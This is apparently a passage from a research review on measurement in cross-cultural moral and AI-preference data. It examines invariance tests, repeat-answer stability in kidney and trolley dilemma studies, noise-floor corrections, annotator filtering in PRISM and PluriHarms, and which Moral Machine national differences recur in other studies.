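In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) rejected that conclusion, arguing that the tests often fail for arithmetical reasons unrelated to how people understand the questions. In a country where nearly everyone agrees, answers on a scale with fixed ends have little room to vary, so the correlations between questions weaken. For example, if half of a country's people say yes to one question and 95% say yes to another, the two can't correlate above 0.23. In a country where half say yes to each, the correlation could reach 1. A test could therefore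 fail because the countries' averages really differ.

They also argued that researchers should judge an index by whether it relates to other features of countries as theory predicts. They found that failing invariance tests made little difference to those relationships. In their view, a value index can resemble a price index, whose parts don't need to rise and fall together.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied that statistical models designed for ordered answer categories can deal with the fixed ends of a scale, and that Welzel and colleagues had not justified treating values like a price index. Their most important objection was that relating an index to other features of countries assumes the scores are comparable, so it can't establish that they are. They gave two examples in which ignoring failed invariance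 substantially distorted the conclusions. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*.

Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood a question differently. But their alternative supports broad patterns better than it supports gaps between particular countries. If measurement errors vary randomly across 100 countries, the index can still correlate with wealth, but a comparison between any two countries may be wrong. If the errors vary with wealth, as response styles might, they could create or strengthen the correlation.

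The Moral Machine team relied on an argument like Welzel and colleagues' when it pointed out that people in countries culturally similar to the United States made choices similar to Americans'. This broad pattern does not show that the measured size of a particular gap, such as the one between American and Chinese choices about age, is correct.

### Missing tests for ratings of AI behavior

No published study appears to test scalar invariance across countries for ratings of AI outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues identify the problem and say that a dataset for such a test would need information about individual annotators and several items for each concept. Many preference datasets record only one overall choice or score per answer, so researchers can't separate how people interpret "better" from what they prefer.

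DICES comes closer, because its raters answered 16 questions about each conversation. But the raters in DICES-350 were all American, so that part of the data could support tests between demographic groups but not between countries. A reply also counts as unsafe if a rater answers "yes" to any question, and a reply can contain misinformation without bias. Testing whether all 16 questions reflect one attitude would therefore make little sense, but researchers could test the questions within each topic, such as harm or bias.

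Until someone runs such tests, comparing how countries rank chatbot replies is safer than comparing their average ratings. A difference in how countries use the scale can't change the rankings if it affects every reply equally, but a mistranslated word or a weaker emotional response in a second language still could.

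## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Two annotators who hold the same view, and who read the question and use the scale the same way, can still give different answers because each person's answers can vary from day to day. To measure how much recorded disagreement comes from this variation, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again. The Moral Machine and most preference datasets lack these repeated answers, but three recent studies of moral dilemmas collected them.

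### Asking the same moral question again

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle, then did so again about a week later. On average, 14% of answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The rate of crossing sides was 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient to get organs for five others, and 20% for a bystander who could redirect poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

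Many participants contributed to these reversals. In the sample, 46% reversed no answers, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed more. If everyone had a 14% chance of reversing each answer, the figures would be 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. The match is close enough to rule out a small group of careless people as the main cause.

Changing an answer is reasonable if the person has thought of a good reason. To test for this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the questions a third time, and 241 people gave usable answers. Changes made for a reason should mostly last. But the odds of reversing an answer in the third round were about five times as high for people who had already reversed their answer to that dilemma as for people who hadn't. Only about 19% of the first round of reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about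 any of them.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated questions up to 20 times. Participants, most of them in the United States, judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. They analyzed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

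When nearly everyone favored the same patient, individuals repeated their choice about 99% of the time. They changed their answers more often on controversial pairs. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 10% to 18%, but the results for individual pairs range from 10% to 14%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's, because Boerstler and colleagues counted how often people departed from their own more common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a rate of 20%, but two of those ten answers, drawn at random, will differ 36% of the time. Judging by the published averages and the spread between participants, answers to the controversial pairs in the second study would differ between two occasions about 17% to 20% of the time, a little below the 23% average that Jenke and King found for ordinary survey questions.

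Haste and misclicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual choice. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1.

Close calls better explain why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's answers how much weight they gave to details such as waiting time and years of life gained. People gave the same answer more often when their weights clearly favored one patient, with a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs. This fits the British results, where many people each changed their answers on one or two dilemmas.

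A further comparison by Boerstler and colleagues probably understates how much more people disagree with each other than with themselves. The researchers fitted statistical models to participants' choices and checked how often the models made the same predictions. In the second study, predictions matched 79.6% of the time for models of the same person in different sessions and 73.4% of the time for models of different people. The same-person figure is lowered by the small number of answers in each session, which is too few to reveal a person's approach exactly. Even when the researchers generated answers from a single fixed rule, predictions from different sessions' models matched only 88.6% of the time. The models of different people were less affected by this problem because each was fitted to all of a person's sessions.

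### Changed reasoning or random variation

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the kidney study, in which 404 people completed at least three sessions about two days apart. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when some details favored one patient and some favored the other.

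The team wanted to know whether people were changing how they decided or just varying at random. They fitted a model to each person's 60 answers in each session and measured how similar that person's models were. Then they divided people at the median on both measures:

| | Similar models across sessions | Changing models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

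People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer details as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or become tired and taken shortcuts. The 55 people with unsteady answers but similar models kept weighing many details in much the same way, so their changes in answers look like random variation around a settled approach.

The 153 people in the last group may only seem to have kept changing their priorities, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will come out differently each time even if the person's approach never changes. The team also reports that changes in these people's models accumulated over the sessions, but this doesn't show that their priorities changed, because a running total of squared changes can never fall.

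Keswani and colleagues got better evidence from a prediction test. They trained an AI model on a person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. If a person's answers varied only at random, the model should predict all later sessions about equally badly. For the 153 people, the model's errors grew with distance from the training session, and this pattern was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Some of these people therefore probably changed how they decided, although increasing carelessness could produce the same pattern.

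Developers of an AI system meant to follow someone's values should have it follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone seldom show which of these caused a particular person's answer to change, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

### The noise floor

Even without knowing why people change their answers, researchers can estimate how much disagreement the changes create. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a two-option question but gives the opposite answer with probability e, independently each time. One person's answers on two occasions differ if exactly one of them is a slip. This happens at the rate:

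d = 2e(1 − e)

Two people who share a view also give different answers if exactly one of them slips, so they too appear to disagree at rate d. This is the noise floor, the disagreement to expect between people who in fact agree. Two people with opposite views appear to disagree unless exactly one of them slips, so their rate is 1 − d. If T is the true share of pairs who hold opposite views, the recorded share D is:

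D = T(1 − d) + (1 − T)d

Solving for T gives:

T = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

If 40% of pairs give different answers and people change their own answers 15% of the time, then T, the share of pairs who actually hold opposite views, is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 36%. Subtracting 15 from 40 would give 25%, which is too low because slips also make some people with opposite views appear to agree.

| People change their own answer | True disagreement if 20% of pairs differ | If 40% differ | If 50% differ |
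|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 39% | 50% |
| 10% | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| 15% | 7% | 36% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 33% | 50% |

Random variation therefore matters most when people nearly agree. It can account for all of a 20% disagreement, but it doesn't change an even split, because errors in the two directions cancel out.

For example, in one of the kidney pairs, participants gave the kidney to one patient in 72% of choices, so two people's choices would differ about 40% of the time. Participants departed from their own usual answer 12.1% of the time, so the noise floor is 21% and true disagreement is about 33%. Their opinions were split closer to 79 to 21 than to 72 to 28. Changeable answers account for a little over a sixth of the recorded disagreement on this pair.

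The value of d has to come from the question being analyzed. People rarely change their answers when nearly everyone agrees, so applying an average rate of 15% to such a question could make a small but firm minority look like random error.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to slip. Suppose half of the participants never slip and the other half slip 20% of the time. Repeating the question would give an average d of 16%, but two people with the same view would appear to disagree 18% of the time. The true noise floor is higher because people who never slip still sometimes appear to disagree with people who do. The kidney example therefore uses the average slip rate instead of the 17% rate of change between two occasions.

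Slips must also be independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, d will be too low. If a confusing question makes many people slip in the same direction, they will agree by mistake, and the formula won't detect it. A sincere change of mind raises d and so counts as noise. And if someone has no view, there is no true answer to recover.

Correcting country results for slips would require each country's slip rate, as with reversed clicks in the Moral Machine, but none of the three studies that repeated questions compared countries.

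*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for separating stable opinions from noise in datasets where several annotators label each item. The method estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves, infers each person's stable opinion, and checks an AI system's predictions against those opinions. On a task of detecting toxic comments, this lowered the system's score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The lower score excludes the estimated noise, so the drop suggests that many annotators had stable opinions that the system's predictions didn't match.

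### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in ratings of chatbots. In PRISM and PluriHarms, they searched for pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

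Both percentages include ratings that may have been sensible. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the chatbot's two answers differed, so the annotator may have liked one more than the other. The paper also doesn't report how often exact repeats received inconsistent scores.

An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, which seems to come from a wider pool. PRISM's 1,500 participants scored up to four opening answers in each of six conversations, which could produce up to 54,000 pairs of different answers to the same message. If the appendix counted those pairs, many of its inconsistencies are ordinary preferences for one answer over another. The same problem would affect the claim that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated.

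PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of these pairs, they judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, they considered asking what personal details a school records about its students worse than asking how it records grades. An annotator who rates the worse prompt as much more harmful is answering sensibly, and the appendix classifies such answers as consistent. But these answers, about 106 in total, seem to make up nearly half of the 240 pairs of ratings that the main text calls inconsistent.

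That leaves three pairs that the team treated as equivalent:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, which is hard to explain as a considered judgment. Smaller differences are easier to defend. One app prompt includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, and the other is a request for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues count a stated safe purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful, so by their own standard these two prompts are not clearly equivalent. They acknowledge that a single researcher made these judgments and that seven pairs are too few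 to generalize from.

Many people's ratings differed between the app prompts, but the differences roughly cancelled out, so the group's average hardly moved. But the reactor wording shifted the average by 15 points, and asking more people would not remove a shift like that. Without exact repeats, we can't tell how much of any one person's difference came from the wording and how much would have occurred anyway.

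### What the 44 repeated ratings show

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the PRISM cases in which one annotator had scored exactly the same answer from the same model to the same message, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
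| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure comes from 44 cases that were all in the sample because their scores conflicted. The team says these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

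The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the answer. They considered this implausible for greetings, so they called every inconsistent rating of a greeting a non-attitude. The strong link they report between content type and category therefore comes largely from how they sorted the cases.

Some of the conflicts may arise because people were comparing the answer with different alternatives. PRISM usually showed opening answers from several models together, so a person could reasonably give the same plain greeting, in reply to the same message, 100 when it was the best of the four and 50 when another model's was warmer.

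Only 4 of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content. The researchers classified three of these as constructed preferences, one as real but unsettled, and none as a non-attitude. This evidence supports leaving greetings out of preference datasets, but it doesn't show that annotators lack views on the moral questions that people most want chatbots to handle well.

### How filtering changed the harm labels

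The claim that filtering flips 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts in PluriHarms rests on another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means that the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, but some of those prompts were benign and others were dangerous. An annotator who gives 5 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a request for help with grooming a child will have widely spread ratings on child harm. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions children will look more consistent, even though the first annotator is paying closer attention to what each prompt asks.

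The correlation between the ratio and a person's average rating was −0.65, in line with the 13-point gap between the more and less consistent halves. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers lean towards permissiveness, but strict raters have little room to vary at the top of the scale, which could produce the same correlation. The ratio compares each person with their own overall spread, which only partly corrects for this.

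In this invented example, a strict annotator gives every prompt 30 points more than a permissive one does, up to the maximum of 100:

| | Five milder prompts on other themes | Five serious prompts on one theme | Ratio for the serious theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive annotator | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.27 |
| Strict annotator | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0.12 |

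Neither annotator has changed an answer or contradicted the other's ordering of the prompts. But the strict annotator's ratio is less than half the permissive annotator's, because the highest ratings in the serious theme bunch up at 100. Filtering by this ratio would remove the permissive annotator, whose views are just as steady.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to trace. In the appendix, the team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The sum is 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure. If the figure came from that sum, it includes 11 changes that resulted from removing the more consistent annotators.

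Many PluriHarms prompts are borderline by design, so some verdicts would probably change whichever half of the annotators the team removed. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts change after removing a random half, which would be a useful comparison.

### Whether to remove inconsistent annotators

The case for filtering holds regardless of that figure, because removing any people who answer at random brings the remaining ratings closer to what people think. Filtering also need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

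A check like this can catch only severe inconsistency. The team recommends 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20 two-option items, someone who changes 15% of their answers on average could easily change from zero to six, so a strict cutoff would remove many ordinary annotators by chance.

Removing people who change their answers also doesn't fit well with how instability seems to work. In the repeated-question studies, many people changed their answers on a few close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to close calls are the most useful for learning where a person draws the line. If a project drops everyone who wavers on borderline prompts, it keeps the people who find those prompts easy, and they may have different values from the people it drops.

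Other researchers worry about losing minority views. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites evidence that recording annotators' disagreements can reveal minority views, and *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls attempts to minimize disagreement a gross oversimplification. Both papers are about disagreement between annotators, and an annotator who disagrees with everyone else may still answer consistently. A good consistency check would keep that person, but one that mistakes permissiveness for inconsistency would discard a minority view as noise.

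Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence that filtering would not mainly affect one demographic group. Among 97 PluriHarms annotators, traits such as gender, race, age and politics explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. These results don't rule out a disproportionate effect on permissive annotators, because people of any background can be permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that existing statistical methods can already handle noisy annotators. They argue that a single noise model would treat ratings that reflect no view the same as ratings that depend on the wording, although only the latter contain usable information. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans in one direction, which standard noise models handle badly. The first argument is convincing, but the second relies on the inconsistency ratio and has the same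 weakness.

The team argues that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. The kidney studies support this, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. The team also argues that systematic errors may not average out in large datasets, as the reactor prompts illustrate. It concedes that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models.

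None of these replies addresses the possibility that the filter removes sincere permissive views. Researchers could test this by having the same annotators rate the same prompts on two different days. An annotator who rates a prompt 30 both times, rather than 30 and then 90, has a steady, permissive view that belongs in the data. Researchers who only want to estimate how much people disagree could also keep every annotator and correct the total for the noise floor.

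## Which national differences recur under other instruments

People can give consistent answers to a badly designed question, so a national difference is more convincing if it reappears in a different task. Three large studies can be compared with the Moral Machine in this way. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had people divide risk between road users in ordinary traffic. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put three versions of the trolley problem on the Moral Machine website. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) worked with 140 laboratories that recruited their own participants.

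| Study | Task | Sample | Countries | What was shared | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, 2018 | Choose who dies in a car crash | Website visitors, at least 100 per country | 130 | Direction of the main preferences | Their strength |
| Krügel and Uhl, 2025 | Position a self-driving car between two road users | Almost 11,000 people | 8 | Weighing how bad a crash would be as well as how likely | Very little |
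| Awad and colleagues, 2020 | Decide whether one person should die to save five | 70,000 website visitors, at least 200 per country | 42 | Ranking of the three dilemmas | How many people accepted each sacrifice |
| Bago and colleagues, 2022 | Rate such a sacrifice from 1 to 9 | 27,502 people, most of them excluded from the main analysis | 45 | Lower ratings when the killing took physical force | Certainty about a second effect |

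### Dividing risk in ordinary traffic

Krügel and Uhl (2022) first used the positioning task in a German survey, reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Participants could move a self-driving car sideways to any of 99 positions between two other road users. Moving closer to one road user made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall risk of a collision was lowest in the middle position. If one vehicle carried five people and the other carried one, moving towards the vehicle with one occupant raised the overall risk but made the deadlier collision less likely.

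On average, the Germans moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people. When the self-driving car was empty, they placed it about 2.3 positions farther from the fuller vehicle for each extra person in that vehicle. With five people in one vehicle and one in the other, the car was therefore about nine positions farther from the fuller vehicle than when each held one person.

Krügel and Uhl found very similar preferences across the eight countries they studied. The vast majority of participants in every country chose a position other than the one that minimized collisions, and the weight they gave to probability and severity hardly differed between countries. Participants in no country gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people worldwide could agree more easily on everyday traffic risk than on crashes.

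The share of people who left the middle position is weaker evidence than it seems that people weigh severity. In a follow-up to the German survey, 51 people were asked to find the position with the lowest chance of an accident. Their average answer was almost exactly right, but judging by the published margin, individual answers typically missed by about 12 positions. Some people who want only to avoid collisions will therefore miss the middle unintentionally. The average shift towards the emptier vehicle is better evidence, because random misses would go equally in both directions.

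The conflict between passengers and everyone else also disappeared in all eight countries. In a dissertation, Krügel (2024) describes how earlier researchers found this conflict in crash dilemmas. People thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but wanted to buy cars that protect passengers at all costs.

A selfish passenger in the positioning task should choose the middle, because any collision kills the passenger too. Yet Germans who imagined being in the car moved it by about 2.0 positions per extra person, nearly as much as those who judged an empty car. This is evidence of concern for others, but at little personal risk. The instructions described an accident as very unlikely, so moving the car raised the passenger's chance of death only slightly, whereas sacrificing oneself in a crash dilemma means certain death. Krügel and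 Uhl make a similar comparison with a person who is more willing to rescue a child from a burning building if there is some chance of surviving. Participants in the German survey also said where the car should drive, not which car they would buy, and the original conflict appeared in answers about buying.

### Shared values or a task that can't show differences

The 99-position scale can record small differences of opinion, but the effect it measures is small compared with the variation between individuals. In the German data, the statistical model's fit implies that people's positions scattered by about 18 steps around the prediction, twice as far as a five-to-one imbalance in severity moved the average position.

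This scatter makes it hard to detect differences between countries. The German estimate of 2.3 positions per extra person came from 795 people and has a standard error of 0.59. If two countries each had an estimate that precise, the margin of error on the difference between them would be:

1.96 × √(0.59² + 0.59²) ≈ 1.6

One country could therefore respond about a third as strongly as another, at 0.7 positions per person versus 2.3, before a comparison would clearly separate them. The eight-country study averaged fewer than 1,400 people per country, and the German survey had 1,807 across all its conditions, so the two studies probably had similar precision. Pooling the conditions would improve precision somewhat.

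The Moral Machine's national differences are smaller than that. In its published plots, the preference for sparing more lives runs from a little under 0.4 to about 0.6, so respondents in the top country weigh the number of lives about one and a half times as strongly as those in the bottom one. In the positioning task, the same ratio would mean about 2.3 positions per person in one country and 1.5 in another, a gap of half the margin of error. The two studies are therefore compatible. Countries may differ in how much weight their respondents give to the number of people, but the difference is too small to matter much for where a car drives in its lane.

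Screening could also make countries look more alike. Of the 4,104 Germans who started the survey, only the 1,807 (44%) who answered two comprehension questions correctly could complete it. The original sample was representative of Germany, but the remaining people may not have been. If such screening selects people who are comfortable with probabilities in every country, it will remove some of the variation between countries as well as the confused answers.

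The task also doesn't specify the car occupants' age, sex or social status, so people who disagree about whether to spare a child or an old man can't show it. The similarity is useful to engineers who set safety distances, but it doesn't contradict the differences over age in the Moral Machine results.

### Three dilemmas in the same order

Visitors to the "Classic" mode of the Moral Machine site saw the switch, footbridge and loop versions of the trolley problem. In the loop version, a man can divert the railcar onto a side track that leads back to the five people, but where one person's body will stop it first. As in the footbridge version, that person's death is what saves the five, but nobody has to push anyone.

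Awad and colleagues counted only users who answered all three questions, in countries where at least 200 people did so. Averaged over the 42 countries, 81% favored the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the order was the same in every country.

Many Labs 2, an independent project, had already tested the smaller of these steps in 19 countries. Participants rated the switch more acceptable than the loop in 17 of them, and the difference was clear in 11. The other two countries showed the reverse order, but their samples were very small and the reversals could be due to chance. The order therefore holds beyond one website and its visitors.

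The percentages carry over less well to other instruments. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, about one in five people who answered in their native language said they would push the man, while 51% of the website's respondents endorsed pushing him. The website's respondents judged what "the man in blue" should do instead of what they would do themselves. They were also an unusual group. Among the approximately 20,000 who gave demographic information, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations accept the footbridge sacrifice more often.

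In the website's data, countries differed considerably in how many people accepted each sacrifice. Americans accepted it much more often than people in China or Japan. The gap between Americans and Chinese has also appeared in better samples. Ahlenius and Tännsjö reported in 2012, using large random samples, that Chinese respondents accepted the sacrifice less often than Americans or Russians in all three dilemmas. Another study found that Chinese participants were less willing than British ones to divert the trolley. A different gap, between Russians and Westerners, appeared in one study but not in the larger random samples.

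The gap between the United States and China is among the best-supported national differences in this research, but it may exaggerate the difference between East and West. This is because the United States ranks near the top of the Western countries, while China and Japan rank near the bottom of the Eastern ones.

Careless answers can't easily explain the differences between countries either. Random clicking pulls results toward 50%, so it could lower a country's 81% for the switch but would barely change a figure already near half, as on the footbridge. But countries also differed on the footbridge, and the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied more among the countries with larger samples. Chance differences should shrink as samples grow, as they did for the gap between the switch and the loop.

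Awad's team linked each country's acceptance of the sacrifice to its relational mobility, which is how easily people there can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the two correlated at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Other research in Western countries had shown that people distrust someone who endorses such sacrifices. The team suggests that where friends are hard to replace, people have more reason to avoid an opinion that might alienate them. The correlations depend mostly on the Asian countries, and there seem to have been only six of those.

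If social pressure explains the gap, it may make some people hide a view they hold, or it may stop them from forming the view at all. If people are hiding their views, those in China and the United States could privately agree more than they say, although the website was anonymous, which gave them less reason to hide anything.

### Physical force in 45 countries

Bago and colleagues recruited a very different sample. About 65% of participants were women, the average age was 26, and many came from university participant pools. Each person rated one trolley dilemma and then a matching one about a speedboat and drowning swimmers. To avoid foreign-language effects, the team analyzed only responses from native speakers of the survey's language.

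The team first tested whether people judge killing someone with physical force to be worse than killing by a switch, when the death saves five people either way. They sorted countries into the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters and tested each separately. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three.

The team excluded 80.6% of the sample for failing attention checks, finding the material confusing, reporting technical problems or already knowing this kind of dilemma. Familiarity alone applied to 53% of participants. The team therefore repeated the analysis with the familiar participants included. The table shows by how many points physical force lowered the average rating.

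| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, all exclusions | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Trolley, familiar people included | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Speedboat, all exclusions | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speedboat, familiar people included | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The effect appears in all twelve cells, but the differences between clusters depend on which participants are excluded. In the speedboat story, with all exclusions applied, people in the East seem more than twice as sensitive to physical force as people in the West. Including the familiar participants makes the three clusters almost identical. A researcher with only the third row could have reported a cultural difference.

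The second question was whether physical force matters more when the death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. In the trolley dilemmas, the Western data strongly supported this effect. The Southern result fell just short of the team's threshold for strong evidence, but passed it easily when participants already familiar with the dilemmas were included. The Eastern result was inconclusive with or without them.

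A clear result in one cluster and an inconclusive result in another don't show that the clusters differ. The team had calculated that it needed 1,800 people per cluster, but after exclusions it had 2,971 in the West, 690 in the South and 323 in the East. The Eastern estimate was close to zero with all exclusions applied, but it was 0.85 points when participants familiar with the dilemmas were included, not far from the Western 1.17. With no exclusions, the Eastern trolley data strongly supported the effect.

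Bago's team had also predicted that people in collectivist countries, which put more emphasis on the group, would react more strongly to force and intention and accept sacrifices less often. They found no strong link between collectivism and these reactions, and no evidence that a country's collectivism predicted how acceptable people found the sacrifice overall. This fits poorly with the Moral Machine, where a similar measure was among the best predictors of national preferences.

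### Why Moral Machine scores track culture

The Moral Machine team treated such predictors as support for its data. One of them, cultural distance from the United States, had a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their ranks.

Awad and colleagues also found that, across 87 countries, individualism correlated at about 0.5 with the preference for sparing more lives. People in collectivist countries favored the young less, which the team connected to respect for elders. Across 122 countries, the quality of a country's laws and institutions, or "rule of law", correlated at about 0.3 with the preference for sparing people who cross legally. Participants favored female characters more in countries where women have better prospects for health and survival.

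These correlations rule out pure chance, but not other systematic causes. Careless clicks weaken every recorded preference, so cultural distance from the United States could predict a country's scores only because such clicks were more common in more distant countries.

The laboratory study gives some reason to take this seriously. Across its two parts, about 47% of Eastern participants failed a question about the trolley dilemma they had just read, compared with 38% of Southern and 34% of Western participants. These rates are only roughly comparable because the clusters contributed different shares of people to the two parts. Eastern participants were also more likely than Western ones to call the material confusing (19% compared with 9%). Bago and colleagues also note that the speedboat story was written for Americans.

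Careless answers could explain the links with individualism and rule of law, since both preferences are weaker in countries that tend to be culturally further from the United States. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the link between inequality and favoring high-status characters. Many of the more unequal countries are poor and culturally distant, so careless answers should have made that preference look weaker there, but it looks stronger.

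The way people found the site could also make visitors from more culturally distant countries resemble Americans less, even if the populations held similar views. In countries culturally close to the United States, people may have found the site through the same technology news and social networks as Americans did. In more distant countries, the link may have spread through other groups.

The explanations predict different results for some feasible tests:

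| Test | If views differ | If carelessness differs | If the kind of visitor differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some dilemmas in every country and correct for changed answers | Correlation stays | Correlation shrinks | Correlation stays |
| Give the dilemmas to random samples of each population | Correlation stays | Correlation stays | Correlation shrinks |
| Compare rule of law with all nine preferences | It mainly predicts the one about legal crossing | It predicts every strong preference | No clear prediction |

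If more than one explanation is true, the correlation would shrink only partly. The third test needs no new data, because the country scores are public. The team has already shown that its specific links hold after controlling for several other features of countries, but those controls don't measure how carefully people answered.

The random-sample result for China and the United States provides a small part of the second test. It suggests that the lower willingness in China to sacrifice one life to save several isn't just due to who visits a website. There seems to be no comparable evidence for age, sex and status.

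### Chatbots and other AI systems

Research on how people in different countries want chatbots to behave is newer, and few studies vary the method. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) comes closest to a repeated test. It simulated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot did things such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. People then rated the chatbot, first in a representative sample of 628 Americans and then in a sample of 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. In both studies, the companionable behavior made people like and trust the chatbot less. The paper emphasizes subgroup differences by age, sex and frequency of AI use, not by country. But participants judged transcripts of someone else's conversation, and a lonely user might react differently.

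*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design affected engagement and trust differently around the world. Its first study surveyed people in ten countries in their own languages, keeping 1,100 after excluding 342 who failed an attention check and 139 for other reasons. Each country except the United States had 100 participants, so a national percentage could be off by about 10 points. Samples of this size are enough to detect a large difference between two countries but not to rank all ten.

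*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), which compared three forms of traffic surveillance, did find a large difference. Chinese participants rated two of them 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations less risky than Europeans and Americans did, while Europeans and Americans barely differed. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of one standard deviation means that the average Chinese rating would be lower than about 84% of American ratings. Some of this gap could come from a reluctance to use the high end of the scale. But perceived risk also depends partly on what people expect to happen, and people who live under different governments may have good reasons to expect different things from the same surveillance.

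Recruitment methods often differ between countries. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had people choose between AI systems with different traits, a format closer to the Moral Machine's than to a rating scale. It recruited Americans, Germans and Australians through Prolific and Chinese participants through Credamo, so any difference between China and the other three countries could come from the platforms. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses a different format but draws on PRISM's participants, all English-speaking crowdworkers. It analyzes what they wrote when asked to describe how an AI should behave.

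The five-country survey behind Community Alignment had much better samples but used only one task. No published study appears to have given two different tasks about chatbot behavior to random samples in several countries.

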